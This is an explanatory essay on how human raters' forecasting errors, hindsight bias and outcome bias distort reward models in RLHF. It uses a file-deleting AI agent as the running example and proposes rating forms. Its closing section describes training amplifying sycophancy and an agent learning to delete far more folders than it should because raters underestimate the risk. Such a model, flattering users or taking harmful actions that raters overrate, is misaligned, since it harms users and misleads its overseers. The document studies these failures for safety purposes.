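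Raters who choose between two answers are in a similar position. If they exaggerate a small difference between the answers, they will pick the same one more consistently, and the reward model fitted to their choices will give the two answers scores that are too far apart. Ignoring what the answers have in common does no harm by itself, because the standard choice rule depends only on the difference in value.

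Errors about value can also hide errors about likelihood. Say the true p is 5%, so the deletion is worth −5.5 minutes. A rater who thinks p is 2% but doubles the loss scores it at −2.2 and correctly rejects it. If the developer then teaches this rater to stop exaggerating losses, the score rises to +3.8 and the rater approves a bad deletion. If the developer instead corrects only the probability, the rater still correctly rejects the deletion, but the score of −20.5 is far too low. A developer who checks only whether raters accept the right actions would have no reason to suspect either error.

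### Predicting someone else's reaction

Most of these experiments asked people about their own feelings, but raters usually have to predict a stranger's, and there is less evidence about that. In experiments published in 2009, Pollmann and Finkenauer found that people also overestimate how much a bad event will affect someone else. Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis lists effects between 0.81 and 1.11 for Pollmann and Finkenauer's three experiments, about as large as for people's own feelings. But Levine and colleagues classify all three as asking about general feelings after a delay, so the objection about misread questions applies to them too.

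Other errors make people underestimate a reaction. In one study that Wilson and Gilbert describe, researchers gave museum visitors a short trivia quiz and offered them either a candy bar or the answers as a reward. Of those who chose before taking the quiz, 79% wanted the candy. Of those who chose afterwards, when they were curious, only 40% did. A third group predicted before the quiz which reward they would want afterwards, and 62% said the candy, so they foresaw less than half of the change. Psychologists call this error a hot-cold empathy gap, in which people in a calm ("cold") state underestimate how a strong ("hot") feeling will change what they want.

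Raters are generally calm, but the users they imagine may not be. Someone who finds a file missing an hour before a deadline is in a hot state, and a calm rater may well underrate how much the loss matters to that person. The impact bias would push the same rater to overrate how long the distress will last. We can't say in general which error is larger, so a developer shouldn't scale scores down on the assumption that raters always exaggerate harm.

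The gap works in the other direction too. When asked how much they would enjoy spaghetti the next morning, hungry people gave higher ratings than people who had eaten. People who had to keep something else in mind while answering expected to like it as much for breakfast as for dinner. They seem to have started from how appetizing it sounded at that moment, and correcting for the time of day took effort. A rater who has only a few seconds per comparison may have the same trouble correcting a first reaction.

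Raters may also be wrong about what users will do. Woodzicka and LaFrance described a job interview to a group of women and asked how they would respond to three sexually harassing questions. Of these women, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one, and 28% said they would confront the interviewer or leave. Other women were then asked the same questions in what they believed was a real interview. All of them answered every question, and none confronted the interviewer or left. The women who imagined the interview expected to feel angry, but those who went through it mostly felt afraid.

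Wilson and Gilbert attribute such mistakes to misconstrual, or imagining a different situation from the one that occurs. The women had pictured an interview in which it would be easy to object. A rater could make a similar mistake when an agent asks for permission before deleting a folder. The rater may score this highly, assuming the user will read the list of files and refuse if anything looks wrong. A real user in the middle of other work might just click "yes". A developer would have to watch users to find out how often that happens, because asking raters what they would do in the user's place would only give another hypothetical answer.

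### The rater's own state

How raters feel while they work can also change their forecasts. Economists call one version of this projection bias, in which people overestimate how much their future preferences will resemble their present ones. In an example from Wilson and Gilbert, a person deciding whether to go to a party next month expects to enjoy it less because she has a cold today.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk extend this idea to people who rate AI. They define a rater state shift as a sustained change in, for example, a rater's mood or attention, brought about by working conditions. It becomes a rater state confound when it changes the recorded preference. If many raters' judgments shift together, the result is correlated rater state bias. Formally, they let the value of an answer depend on the rater's state s. The probability of choosing A over B in that state is

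P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(R(A, s) − R(B, s))

and the reward model learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states in the data. Their argument is analytical, so any numbers put into it are illustrative.

In the file deletion example, if raters correctly put p at 2% and β in the choice rule is again 0.5 per minute, they normally value the deletion at +3.8 minutes and choose it 87% of the time. After hours of distressing work, they imagine the loss as twice as bad, value the deletion at −2.2 minutes, and choose it 25% of the time. If 30% of the choices come from distressed raters, the deletion is chosen 68% of the time, and the reward model estimates its value at about +1.5 minutes. Once that share passes 60%, the estimate turns negative and the agent learns to avoid a useful action.

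The real share is unknown. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label or moderate harmful content, with much less about people who rank answers. They suggest that strain might affect the rankings if workers move between the two kinds of task and carry it with them, or if the answers they rank are themselves distressing.

The direction of the change is just as uncertain, because a tired rater might become numb to losses instead of more sensitive to them. If the rater then thought a lost file would set someone back only 150 minutes, they would value the deletion at +6.8 and approve it 97% of the time. A developer could find out which way raters change by giving them the same set of deletions at the beginning and end of a work shift and asking each time how bad the loss would be.

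## Asking before or after the outcome is known

A developer could avoid errors in raters' forecasts by waiting a month after an AI deletes files, finding out whether anybody needed them, and then asking for a rating. But knowing the outcome causes other errors. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was (hindsight bias). They also tend to judge the same decision better or worse depending on its outcome (outcome bias). The experiments on these biases had people judge wars, doctors, investors and company directors, not AI systems.

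### How a known result changes the odds

This research began with the experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975), in which students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading an extra sentence, which named a different outcome as the true one for each group. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they thought it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For example, students who didn't know the result gave a Gurkha victory a probability of 21%, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 38%.

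The result also changed which facts seemed important. The students read that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Those who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, a rater who knows that somebody needed a deleted file may give too much weight to a log entry showing that a program opened the folder last month, and conclude that the agent should have foreseen the loss.

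Asking people to ignore the result made little difference. The gap was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff told 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and 8.7 points when he asked 94 more to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome. Raters face much the same task when a developer asks them to judge an agent only by what it could have known at the time. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) also reports that telling people about the bias has no discernible effect.

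Fischhoff also calculated that learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 2% chance that somebody needs one of the old files, and then learns that somebody did. Doubling the odds raises p to 3.9%, above the break-even point of 3.2%, so the rater now thinks the agent should have left the folder alone. Another rater correctly puts p at 5% and then learns that nobody needed anything. If the odds of that result double, p falls to 2.6% and this rater now approves of a bad decision. The second case is less certain, because Fischhoff found that learning of an expected outcome changed people's estimates less than learning of a surprising one. But multiplying the odds by 1.6 would be enough to change this rater's verdict.

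Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. According to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the version in which people try to ignore the outcome and found a bias of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025) tried the same version with 431 people in Brazil and reported no significant difference between the groups in *Hindsight Bias*. When they pooled all their comparisons, they got a small bias of 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37. That interval excludes zero, so their results suggest a weak effect more than no effect. FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto (2024), but describes its result in almost the same words as the Brazilian study's abstract, so the two may not be independent.

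Two older meta-analyses found averages of 0.35 and 0.39. It seems safe to expect some hindsight bias from raters, but not to assume it will double the odds.

Some of the change can also be reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four nearly identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas. After another Gurkha victory, the judge could sensibly raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha win from two in four to three in five. Likewise, a rater who knows nothing about old files should learn something from a loss. The mistake is to believe that the agent or the rater could have known beforehand what the outcome taught.

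### Judging a decision by its luck

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether outcomes influence people's judgments of a decision even when they know the risk. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

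The researchers asked eight of the students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four said they hadn't done so, yet all four had rated the successes higher.

The students may have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey had 40 students rate decisions about gambles on a fair roulette wheel, from −30 to 30. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. Students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Their ratings also depended on the gamble's result when he turned it down. Taking the $200 averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

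Rating actions after the outcome is known could be a problem for cautious agents. When there is a 5% chance that someone will need the files in a folder, leaving the folder alone is the right decision, but 95% of the time nobody will need them. A rater who learns that nobody needed them may mark the agent down for wasting disk space.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation experiment in a preregistered online study of 692 people. In the original, each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it. This time each person saw only one version, and the bias was much larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations compared with 0.21 to 0.53. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed a bias of 0.64. A rater who scores an agent's action afterwards usually sees only the result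 that occurred, so the larger figures are the better guide.

An outcome can still be fair evidence about a decision when the rater doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey call this missing knowledge actor information. If an agent deletes a folder and the rater doesn't know what it checked first, a loss is a reason to suspect that it checked too little. If the rater can read a complete log of the checks and knows how often such deletions go wrong, the loss is not further evidence against the decision.

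### Whether one bias causes the other

A loss can lower a rating in two ways. It can make the rater think the loss was likelier all along, or it can make the decision look worse even if the rater's estimate of the odds stays the same. Only the second effect was possible with the roulette wheel, since everyone knew the odds. Both are possible with a real deletion, and it matters which is larger because telling raters the true probability of a loss would prevent only the first.

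Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues, in *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?*, studied this question using three data sets of 79 to 121 people each. The decisions were a couple's investment of their savings, a social worker's failure to report a child's broken arm, and a gun control law. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect on one judgment passes through another. For the investment, none of the outcome's effect passed through judgments of likelihood. According to their summary, some of it did for the other two decisions, but the direct effect was larger.

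*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń) reports ten experiments on blame with 2,043 people. In the first, a strawberry farmer spends her flood protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. In one version the river stays low, and in the other it floods and kills a worker and his two children. People who read about the deaths blamed her more, largely because they thought she had less reason to expect a dry year and should have been aware of the risk. The flood had no significant direct effect on blame once the researchers controlled for those two judgments, but about two thirds of its effect on punishment remained. Nobes et al. (2023) also found that outcomes influenced blame mainly through perceived negligence, while influencing punishment directly as well, and they discuss whether this is bias or a reasonable change of mind.

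These findings conflict less than they seem to, because participants answered different questions. Negligence means ignoring a risk that one should have noticed, so people judging it must consider how large the risk was. People asked whether a decision was good can answer based on how things went. On an audit form, asking whether an agent was careless may therefore invite more hindsight bias, while asking for an overall score may invite more outcome bias.

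Mediation analysis also can't show which judgment came first. Someone who is angry about a death may decide to blame the farmer and then raise their estimate of the probability of a flood to justify the blame. But the roulette experiment shows that outcome bias can occur without hindsight bias, so giving raters the correct odds can't completely eliminate it.

### The same conduct before and after a bad result

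Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much timing affects judgments of a whole case. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or loose boats could jam under the bridge and cause a flood. For $100,000 a year, the city could pay an operator to raise the bridge in time. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. The file deletion involves the same kind of calculation.

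One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing before the winter, and six of the 25 students (24%) would have hired the operator. A second group heard nearly identical evidence as a trial after a flood, with instructions to use only what the city had known at the time. In this group, 15 of 26 students (58%) found the city liable for not hiring an operator. In a third group, the judge also warned the students about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways things could have gone. These instructions made almost no difference, and 14 of 25 students (56%) found the city liable.

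The study was small, and a trial may make people more inclined to blame someone. The gap between the groups also doesn't show which one was right. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people might underestimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, in which case the planning group made the mistake. Similarly, a rater who raises their estimate of a deletion's risk from 2% to 3.9% after a loss has moved closer to the true 5%, though for a bad reason.

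Professionals make similar errors. *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 633 insolvency specialists, most of whom investigate or decide on directors' liability in their work. All read about a chief executive's risky plan to save a company, and half also read that the company went bankrupt. On an 11-point scale where higher is worse, those who weren't told the outcome rated the plan 4.8 on average, and those who were told rated it 6.2, about two thirds of a standard deviation higher. The estimated chance of bankruptcy rose only from 48% to 52%, about a fifth of a standard deviation. As in Quinn and colleagues' data, knowing the outcome changed people's opinion of the decision much more than their estimate of the risk.

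*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) reports a study in which 112 anesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases of patient injury. Each case had a second version, identical except that a temporary injury was made permanent or a permanent one temporary. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The difference was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Since every reviewer knew that the patient had been hurt, the study measures the effect of how bad the injury was. It doesn't show how they would have rated the care before anything went wrong.

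Hiring experts is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Strohmaier and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which experts and non-experts showed about the same amount of hindsight bias.

### A harmful action that usually turns out well

Even raters with neither bias can mislead a developer if the harm is rare. Suppose p is 5%, so the deletion is worth −5.5 minutes on average. The developer waits until it is clear whether anybody needed the files, then asks for a thumbs up or thumbs down. If every rater judges the result correctly, 95% of the ratings are thumbs up, because 95% of deletions turn out well.

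If the raters are choosing between the deletion and leaving the folder alone, the usual choice rule (with β at 0.5 per minute, as before) converts that 95% into a value of about +5.9 minutes. More ratings only make this wrong answer look more certain. Most ratings will be favorable whenever p is below 50%, and the break-even point is far lower than that.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fail because they give equal weight to a gain of 10 minutes and a loss of 300. A five-point scale has a milder form of the same problem. If a good result gets a 4 and a lost file gets a 1, the average is 3.85, well above the neutral score of 3. For the average to be correct, the loss has to count 30 times as much as the gain, so raters need to answer in minutes, money or some other unit with no upper limit.

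Ratings in minutes do average −5.5 in the long run, but no single deletion is worth anything like that. Each one either gains 10 minutes or loses 300. The standard deviation, which measures the spread from case to case, is

310 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 68 minutes

and the average over n deletions has a standard error, or typical error, of 68/√n. To tell −5.5 from zero, a developer would usually want it to be at least two standard errors away. That requires √n to be about 2 × 68/5.5, or roughly 25, which means some 600 deletions. Even then the observed average has only about an even chance of being far enough below zero. For an 80% chance, the developer needs about 1,200.

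With fewer cases, the average can easily have the wrong sign. In 30 deletions, there is a 21% chance that nobody loses a file, which makes the average +10. In 100 deletions, the average is negative only if there are at least four losses, and there is a 26% chance of three or fewer. Asking more raters about the same deletions doesn't help, because the variation comes from how many of the deletions cause a loss.

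How many cases a developer needs depends heavily on how rare the harm is. Here are three actions that are all worth −5.5 minutes on average and gain 10 minutes when they go well:

| Chance of harm | Loss when it happens | Cases needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 minutes | about 32 |
| 5% | 300 minutes | about 600 |
| 0.5% | 3,090 minutes | about 6,300 |

The averaging also works only if raters score the result. Suppose they score the decision instead, and learning the result doubles the odds they assign to that result. Raters who had correctly put p at 5% would then value the deletion at about +2 minutes after a good result and −19.5 minutes after a loss. The average is about +1, so the developer would approve the deletion no matter how many cases were averaged.

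### Choosing when to ask

A developer who wants to know how good a result was should wait until the result is known, then ask raters about it instead of the decision. This works best when a single outcome is enough to answer the question, as when one delivery shows whether a television really has 8K resolution.

A developer who wants to learn whether agents should take a certain kind of action has to compare the error in raters' forecasts with the random variation in outcomes. If raters put p at 2% when it is really 5%, their forecasts are off by 9.3 minutes, however many people the developer asks. The average of real results is typically closer than that after about 53 deletions. If the raters are off by only one percentage point, their error is 3.1 minutes, and it takes about 475 deletions for the average to be more accurate. So waiting for outcomes makes sense when harm is common or the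 developer can observe many outcomes. When harm is rare and outcomes are few, foresight ratings are better, preferably with separate estimates of the probability and the loss.

Observing real outcomes also means letting the harm happen. If 5% of deletions remove a file someone needed, about 30 people would lose such a file in 600 deletions. Simulating outcomes avoids this harm, but it helps only if the simulator gets the frequency of rare losses right.

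To judge the agent itself, raters should see what it knew and checked, but not the outcome. When there is no record of what it checked, the outcome of a single case is some evidence, but weak. Suppose a careful agent loses a needed file in 5% of deletions and a careless one in 10%, and the rater thinks each equally likely. One loss should raise the probability that the agent is careless from 50% to 67%, while one deletion without a loss should lower it only to 49%.

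A developer can also ask at both times, if it records the first answer before the result is known. Fischhoff describes a study in which students estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Asking early may also make the later rating a little fairer, since Kneer and Skoczeń found that estimating the risk before learning the outcome somewhat reduced the outcome's effect.

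## Wording the question and preparing raters

A rater's answer depends partly on how the question is worded and on what the rater has just read. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that human feedback reflects the interface as well as people's preferences, and they cite work that treats preference modeling as a form of survey design. The wording of the item being rated can also matter. In a survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording, and their scores differed by 17.7 points on average. Only one of the two differences was statistically significant, so the figure is very rough.

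Psychologists have tested several ways to improve people's forecasts, and a developer could build most of them into a rating form. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on people who rate AI actions for training. The closest experiment had people review plans written by AI.

### Asking about likelihood and value separately

An overall score combines an estimate of how likely a loss is with an estimate of how bad it would be. A developer can instead ask raters for each estimate separately and do the arithmetic. Suppose a rater says there is a 4% chance that somebody will need a deleted file, and that losing it would mean 300 minutes of extra work. The expected loss is 12 minutes, so if the expected gain is 9.6 minutes, the deletion is worth 9.6 − 12 = −2.4 minutes. The developer can also compare each estimate with real cases to see which is inaccurate.

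The evidence for this step is indirect. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) cites research suggesting that people judge better when they split a complex decision into simpler ones. It also describes work by Hashemi and colleagues, who halved the error in a language model's predictions of human judgments by using calibrated scores for several qualities of a text. They compared this with uncalibrated methods, so some of the improvement may come from calibration rather than from splitting up the score. Lambert lists as an open question how feedback on several scales compares with simple choices between two answers.

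Calculating expected value means multiplying the two estimates, with likelihood as a probability and impact in minutes or money. The worksheet in the Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* instead has people rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for likelihood and again for impact, then add the two numbers. Adding puts a certain but trivial annoyance (10 + 1 = 11) above a moderate problem (5 + 5 = 10).

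Raters may find counts easier than percentages. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) cites several studies in which people reasoned more accurately when a problem was stated as frequencies. The file-deletion question should be about 1,000 folders instead of 100, because the break-even point of 3.2% is 32 in 1,000 but falls between three and four in 100.

### Giving raters the record of similar cases

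In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster finds similar past cases, works out how often each result occurred, and starts from those figures instead of the details of the new plan. Kahneman and Tversky proposed it in 1979 to correct optimistic plans, and several governments now use it for transport projects. If past IT projects cost an average of 73% more than planned, a planner would add about that much to the next estimate.

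*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles on the method and finds generally positive but mixed results. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method made cost forecasts more accurate. In a test on a single construction project, it beat two common alternatives, but only when the past projects used for comparison were similar enough. A study of Icelandic roads found little need for it because the existing estimates were good. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen) presents a case in which the method made estimates less accurate.

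Greater caution can also rule out good choices. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some worthwhile dams as well as bad ones, with no overall economic gain. Similarly, raters shown a record of losses from riskier folders than the one in question could reject useful deletions.

Chang and colleagues studied individual forecasters in a four-year tournament in which volunteers predicted events such as missile tests. They randomly assigned some volunteers to training that took less than an hour. Trained forecasters were 6% to 12% more accurate than untrained ones, depending on the year. The training covered several techniques. Forecasts that people explained by comparison with similar cases tended to be more accurate, but forecasters chose when to make such comparisons, so the comparisons may not have caused the improvement. Chang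 and colleagues also note that merely teaching people about biases is the least effective kind of training.

It's hard to say what a gain of 6% to 12% would mean for rare losses. The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between forecast probabilities and outcomes. If p is really 5%, a rater who always answers 2% has an expected score only about 2% worse than one who always answers 5%, even though the two answers lead to opposite decisions about the deletion.

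The developer also has to decide which cases count as similar. Suppose the developer has records of 400 deletions of old folders, and somebody needed a file from 20 of those folders. The estimate of p is then 5%, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The developer might prefer to use only the 40 folders that belonged to accountants, because the current user is an accountant, but the standard error would then rise to about 3.4 points, which is too large to tell 5% from the break-even point.

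Raters can start from the broad record and adjust for the details of the case. Suppose the agent searched the user's projects and found no links to the files. If such searches find no links twice as often for folders nobody needs as for folders somebody needs, the odds of a loss halve and p falls from 5% to about 2.6%, so the rater should now approve. Cantarelli and colleagues describe simulations in which combining the record with a case-specific forecast produced less error than using either alone.

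### Assuming that the action has failed

Another technique, prospective hindsight, is to imagine that something has already happened and then explain why. Its best-known use is the premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and lists the reasons. Gary Klein, who popularized the premortem, recommends describing the failure dramatically. In the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, which summarizes his instructions, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and see a "complete, total, embarrassing disaster". The exercise takes about an hour.

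In a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, participants who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than those who imagined that it might occur. Klein later wrote that this technique improves people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30%, and people often cite the study as evidence that it improves forecasts. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons.

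Later experiments have mostly measured confidence. Collins describes one in which 178 students evaluated a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Assuming that the plan had failed (a premortem) reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. But after the students thought of solutions, confidence rebounded most in the premortem group. A rater might likewise think of a backup that would make the deletion safe, and then raise the score even though the agent doesn't plan to make one.

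In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students evaluated a plan for handling a security breach at their university. Confidence fell more among those who imagined failure than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, working in groups made no significant difference, so the method may suit raters, who usually work alone.

There is some evidence that a premortem also improves the reasons people give. Gallop and Bischoff asked teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers to look for risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel judged that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams were also better at spotting the unlikely problems that planners had missed in the real project.

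But raters who come up with more or better reasons won't necessarily estimate p more accurately. Assuming a failure in order to explain it can make the failure seem more likely, just as imagining an election victory does. Suppose a premortem doubles the odds a rater gives to a loss, from 2% to 3.9%, so the rater now rejects the deletion. That is correct if the true p is 5%, but if it is 2%, the rater has rejected an action worth +3.8 minutes. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes judging such techniques by calibration, meaning that people who say they are 80% sure should be right about 80% of the time. By that standard, a premortem helps overconfident raters and harms those who were already well calibrated.

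Premortems can also change what people blame for failure. In *Problems with Premortems*, which covers four studies with 2,345 participants, Gandhi (2021) found that people who imagined failing at tasks such as sports predictions and health goals became less confident and put more of the blame on things outside their control. They were no more likely to act to improve their results. Raters have less reason to make excuses for an agent than for themselves, but the form should still make clear that a loss counts whoever causes it. The Alliance for Decision Education's worksheet has people discard scenarios they can't control, which makes sense for a team fixing its plan but would make a rater's estimate of p too low.

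A less dramatic approach is to have raters look for unsupported assumptions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither.

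The question about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, and it didn't increase mental effort. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so raters' preferences are a poor basis for choosing between questions. Doing both exercises may have been useless or even harmful. These were writing tasks, and the "what if" question didn't ask anyone to assume a failure, so the results are only a rough guide to premortems on file deletions, but they do suggest keeping the form short.

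### Considering the opposite

After explaining why an action might fail, a rater can explain why it might succeed, which should partly offset the effect of imagining only one result. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes this technique, called "consider the opposite", and cites Hirt and Markman's finding that considering any other outcome helps about as much. It also reports little evidence that the technique improves doctors' reasoning.

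A general reminder is probably not enough, since the judge's request to think of other outcomes had almost no effect in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment. Having raters write down specific reasons might work better, but they shouldn't have to write many. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) argue that people are influenced both by the reasons they think of and by how easily those reasons come to mind. On their account, struggling to think of 12 ways to fail has the same effect as easily thinking of three ways to succeed.

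This makes it risky to ask raters to list everything that could go wrong. Someone who runs out of ideas after five may conclude that the deletion is safe. If the developer already knows of 25 reasons people might need old files, it would be better to give raters that list and ask them to add one or two.

### Judging how much a loss will matter

Defocusing is an exercise in which people first list what else will be going on at the time of an event, then predict how the event will make them feel. It made football fans' predictions more realistic in a study by Wilson and colleagues.

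The list should probably be about a specific day in the near future. Wilson and Gilbert describe a study in which people included some annoyances, such as a chemistry test, when they imagined a good day tomorrow, but only pleasant things when they imagined a good day a year away.

Defocusing may not work for every kind of event. Ubel and colleagues studied predictions about life with a health problem (discussed in Walsh and Ayton, 2009). Exercises that drew attention to how people adapt reduced the bias, and they concluded that failing to foresee adaptation better explained it. When raters judge a chatbot's advice about living with an illness, a question about what the user will have gotten used to in a year may therefore help more than a list of the user's other activities.

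Neither exercise belongs on the form for the file deletion, because a rater who has just pictured a busy and cheerful week might underestimate the work of replacing a lost file. The exercises make sense when the user's feelings are the result that matters, as with advice about a breakup or a move to another city.

Raters can also learn from people who have already been through the event. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert (2009) had 25 students predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. As Time described it, each woman saw either the man's photograph and profile or only another woman's numerical rating of her date with him. Those who saw the rating predicted more accurately. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about being evaluated by a peer, had the same result. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) put the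 improvement at 30% to 60%.

People don't expect other people's reports to help. According to Discover, 84% of the women still believed that a profile would help them more with a future date than another woman's rating would. Raters may therefore ignore reports from other users unless the form shows those reports next to the question.

One report could mislead a rater about losses that vary widely, even though one was enough for a speed date. Suppose that 20 lost files are on record, and that 18 of the owners lost 100 minutes each and the other two lost 2,100 minutes each, for an average of 300. A rater who sees one case picked at random will most likely see a loss of 100 minutes, and at a p of 5% will value the deletion at +4.5 minutes instead of −5.5. The form should show the average and the spread. The developer also needs to ask everyone who lost a file, because those who complain without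 being asked probably lost more time than most.

### Hiding the result until raters have judged the decision

For an audit after the fact, the surest way to prevent hindsight bias and outcome bias is to hide the outcome from the rater. The developer shows the rater the log up to the deletion, saves their judgment of the decision, and only then reveals what happened and asks how good or bad the result was. In the drawbridge experiment, students who knew about the flood were more than twice as likely as those who didn't to conclude that the city had needed an operator.

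To hide the result from raters, the log must leave out the user's complaint and the agent's later apology. The choice of cases can also offer clues about the result. If raters know that half of the deletions in an audit ended in a loss, they can reasonably assume a 50% chance for each one. Auditors should either include good and bad results in their usual proportions or tell raters to judge by the usual rate of loss.

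When raters already know the result, it may help to ask them for two estimates, one using that knowledge and one setting it aside. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which people first estimated the probability of an outcome in light of what had happened, averaging 59%. When they then had to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they averaged 49%, a drop about as large as the usual hindsight bias. Fischhoff found little benefit from telling people to ignore the result, but those people gave only one estimate. Giving both may make the difference easier to see. Hiding the result is still safer, because raters then don't have to correct for knowing it.

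### A sample form

Here is a form for a foresight rating of the file deletion, with invented details:

> The agent proposes to delete a folder of 412 files, all more than two years old. It searched the user's projects and found no links to them. You can open the full log of its checks.
>
> In 20 of 400 earlier deletions of similar folders, somebody needed a file within a year. On average, 300 minutes were lost in those cases. About 100 minutes were lost in each of 18 cases, and about 2,100 in each of the other two.
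>
> 1. What is the agent assuming in its plan? Name up to three things, and mark any that the log doesn't confirm.
> 2. Suppose somebody needs one of the files within a year. Give up to three likely reasons. Now suppose nobody does, and give up to three reasons.
> 3. Out of 1,000 folders like this one, in how many would somebody need a file within a year?
> 4. If somebody needed a file from this folder, how many minutes would be lost on average?
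> 5. If nobody did, how many minutes would the deletion save?
> 6. Should the agent delete the folder or leave it alone?

Only a random half of the raters should get question 2, because it combines a premortem with considering the opposite and might make answers worse. The developer can then check which half's answers to question 3 are closer to the real rate of loss. If nearly everyone answers 50, the raters are just repeating the record, and the developer could use the record without them.

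Question 6 is a check on the others. A rater who answers 40, 300 and 10 to questions 3 to 5 has valued the deletion at −2.4 minutes. If that rater chooses to delete the folder, either one of the numbers is wrong or the rater cares about something missing from the form, such as the user's privacy.

The form is slow. If each rating takes three minutes, 1,000 ratings take 50 hours. Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent about four seconds on each pair of clips, and at that pace 1,000 ratings take a little over an hour. A developer could use the form only for actions that are hard to undo, or use it on a small sample to find out how far off the quick ratings are.

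Any hindsight rating should be on a second page that opens only after the rater has submitted the first. There, the rater would read what happened to the files and then say how many minutes the deletion had gained or lost.

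## Simulating outcomes before asking for a rating

Better questions reduce the errors in raters' forecasts, but some will remain. Training makes these matter more because a system trained on ratings produces more of whatever raters overrate, including explanations that lead them to expect too much. One remedy is to simulate an action's consequences and show them to raters before asking for a score. The developer then gets a kind of hindsight rating without waiting months for real users to report back.

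### How training amplifies a shared error

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes a chatbot more sycophantic, or inclined to agree with a user's mistaken belief. The problem seems to start with the ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of human preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. The mathematics in Shapira et al. applies just as well to actions whose consequences raters misjudge.

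In an idealized form of RLHF, training changes the probability of each possible output according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(λr)

where r is the reward model's score and λ is the strength of the training. Suppose an agent proposes deleting 10% of the old folders it finds. The true p is 5%, but raters believe it is 2%, so the reward model scores deletion at +3.8 minutes and leaving the folder alone at zero. With λ at 0.5 per minute, the trained agent deletes 43% of folders. With λ at 1, it deletes 83%. Had the reward model learned the correct value of −5.5, the share would have fallen below 1% in both cases.

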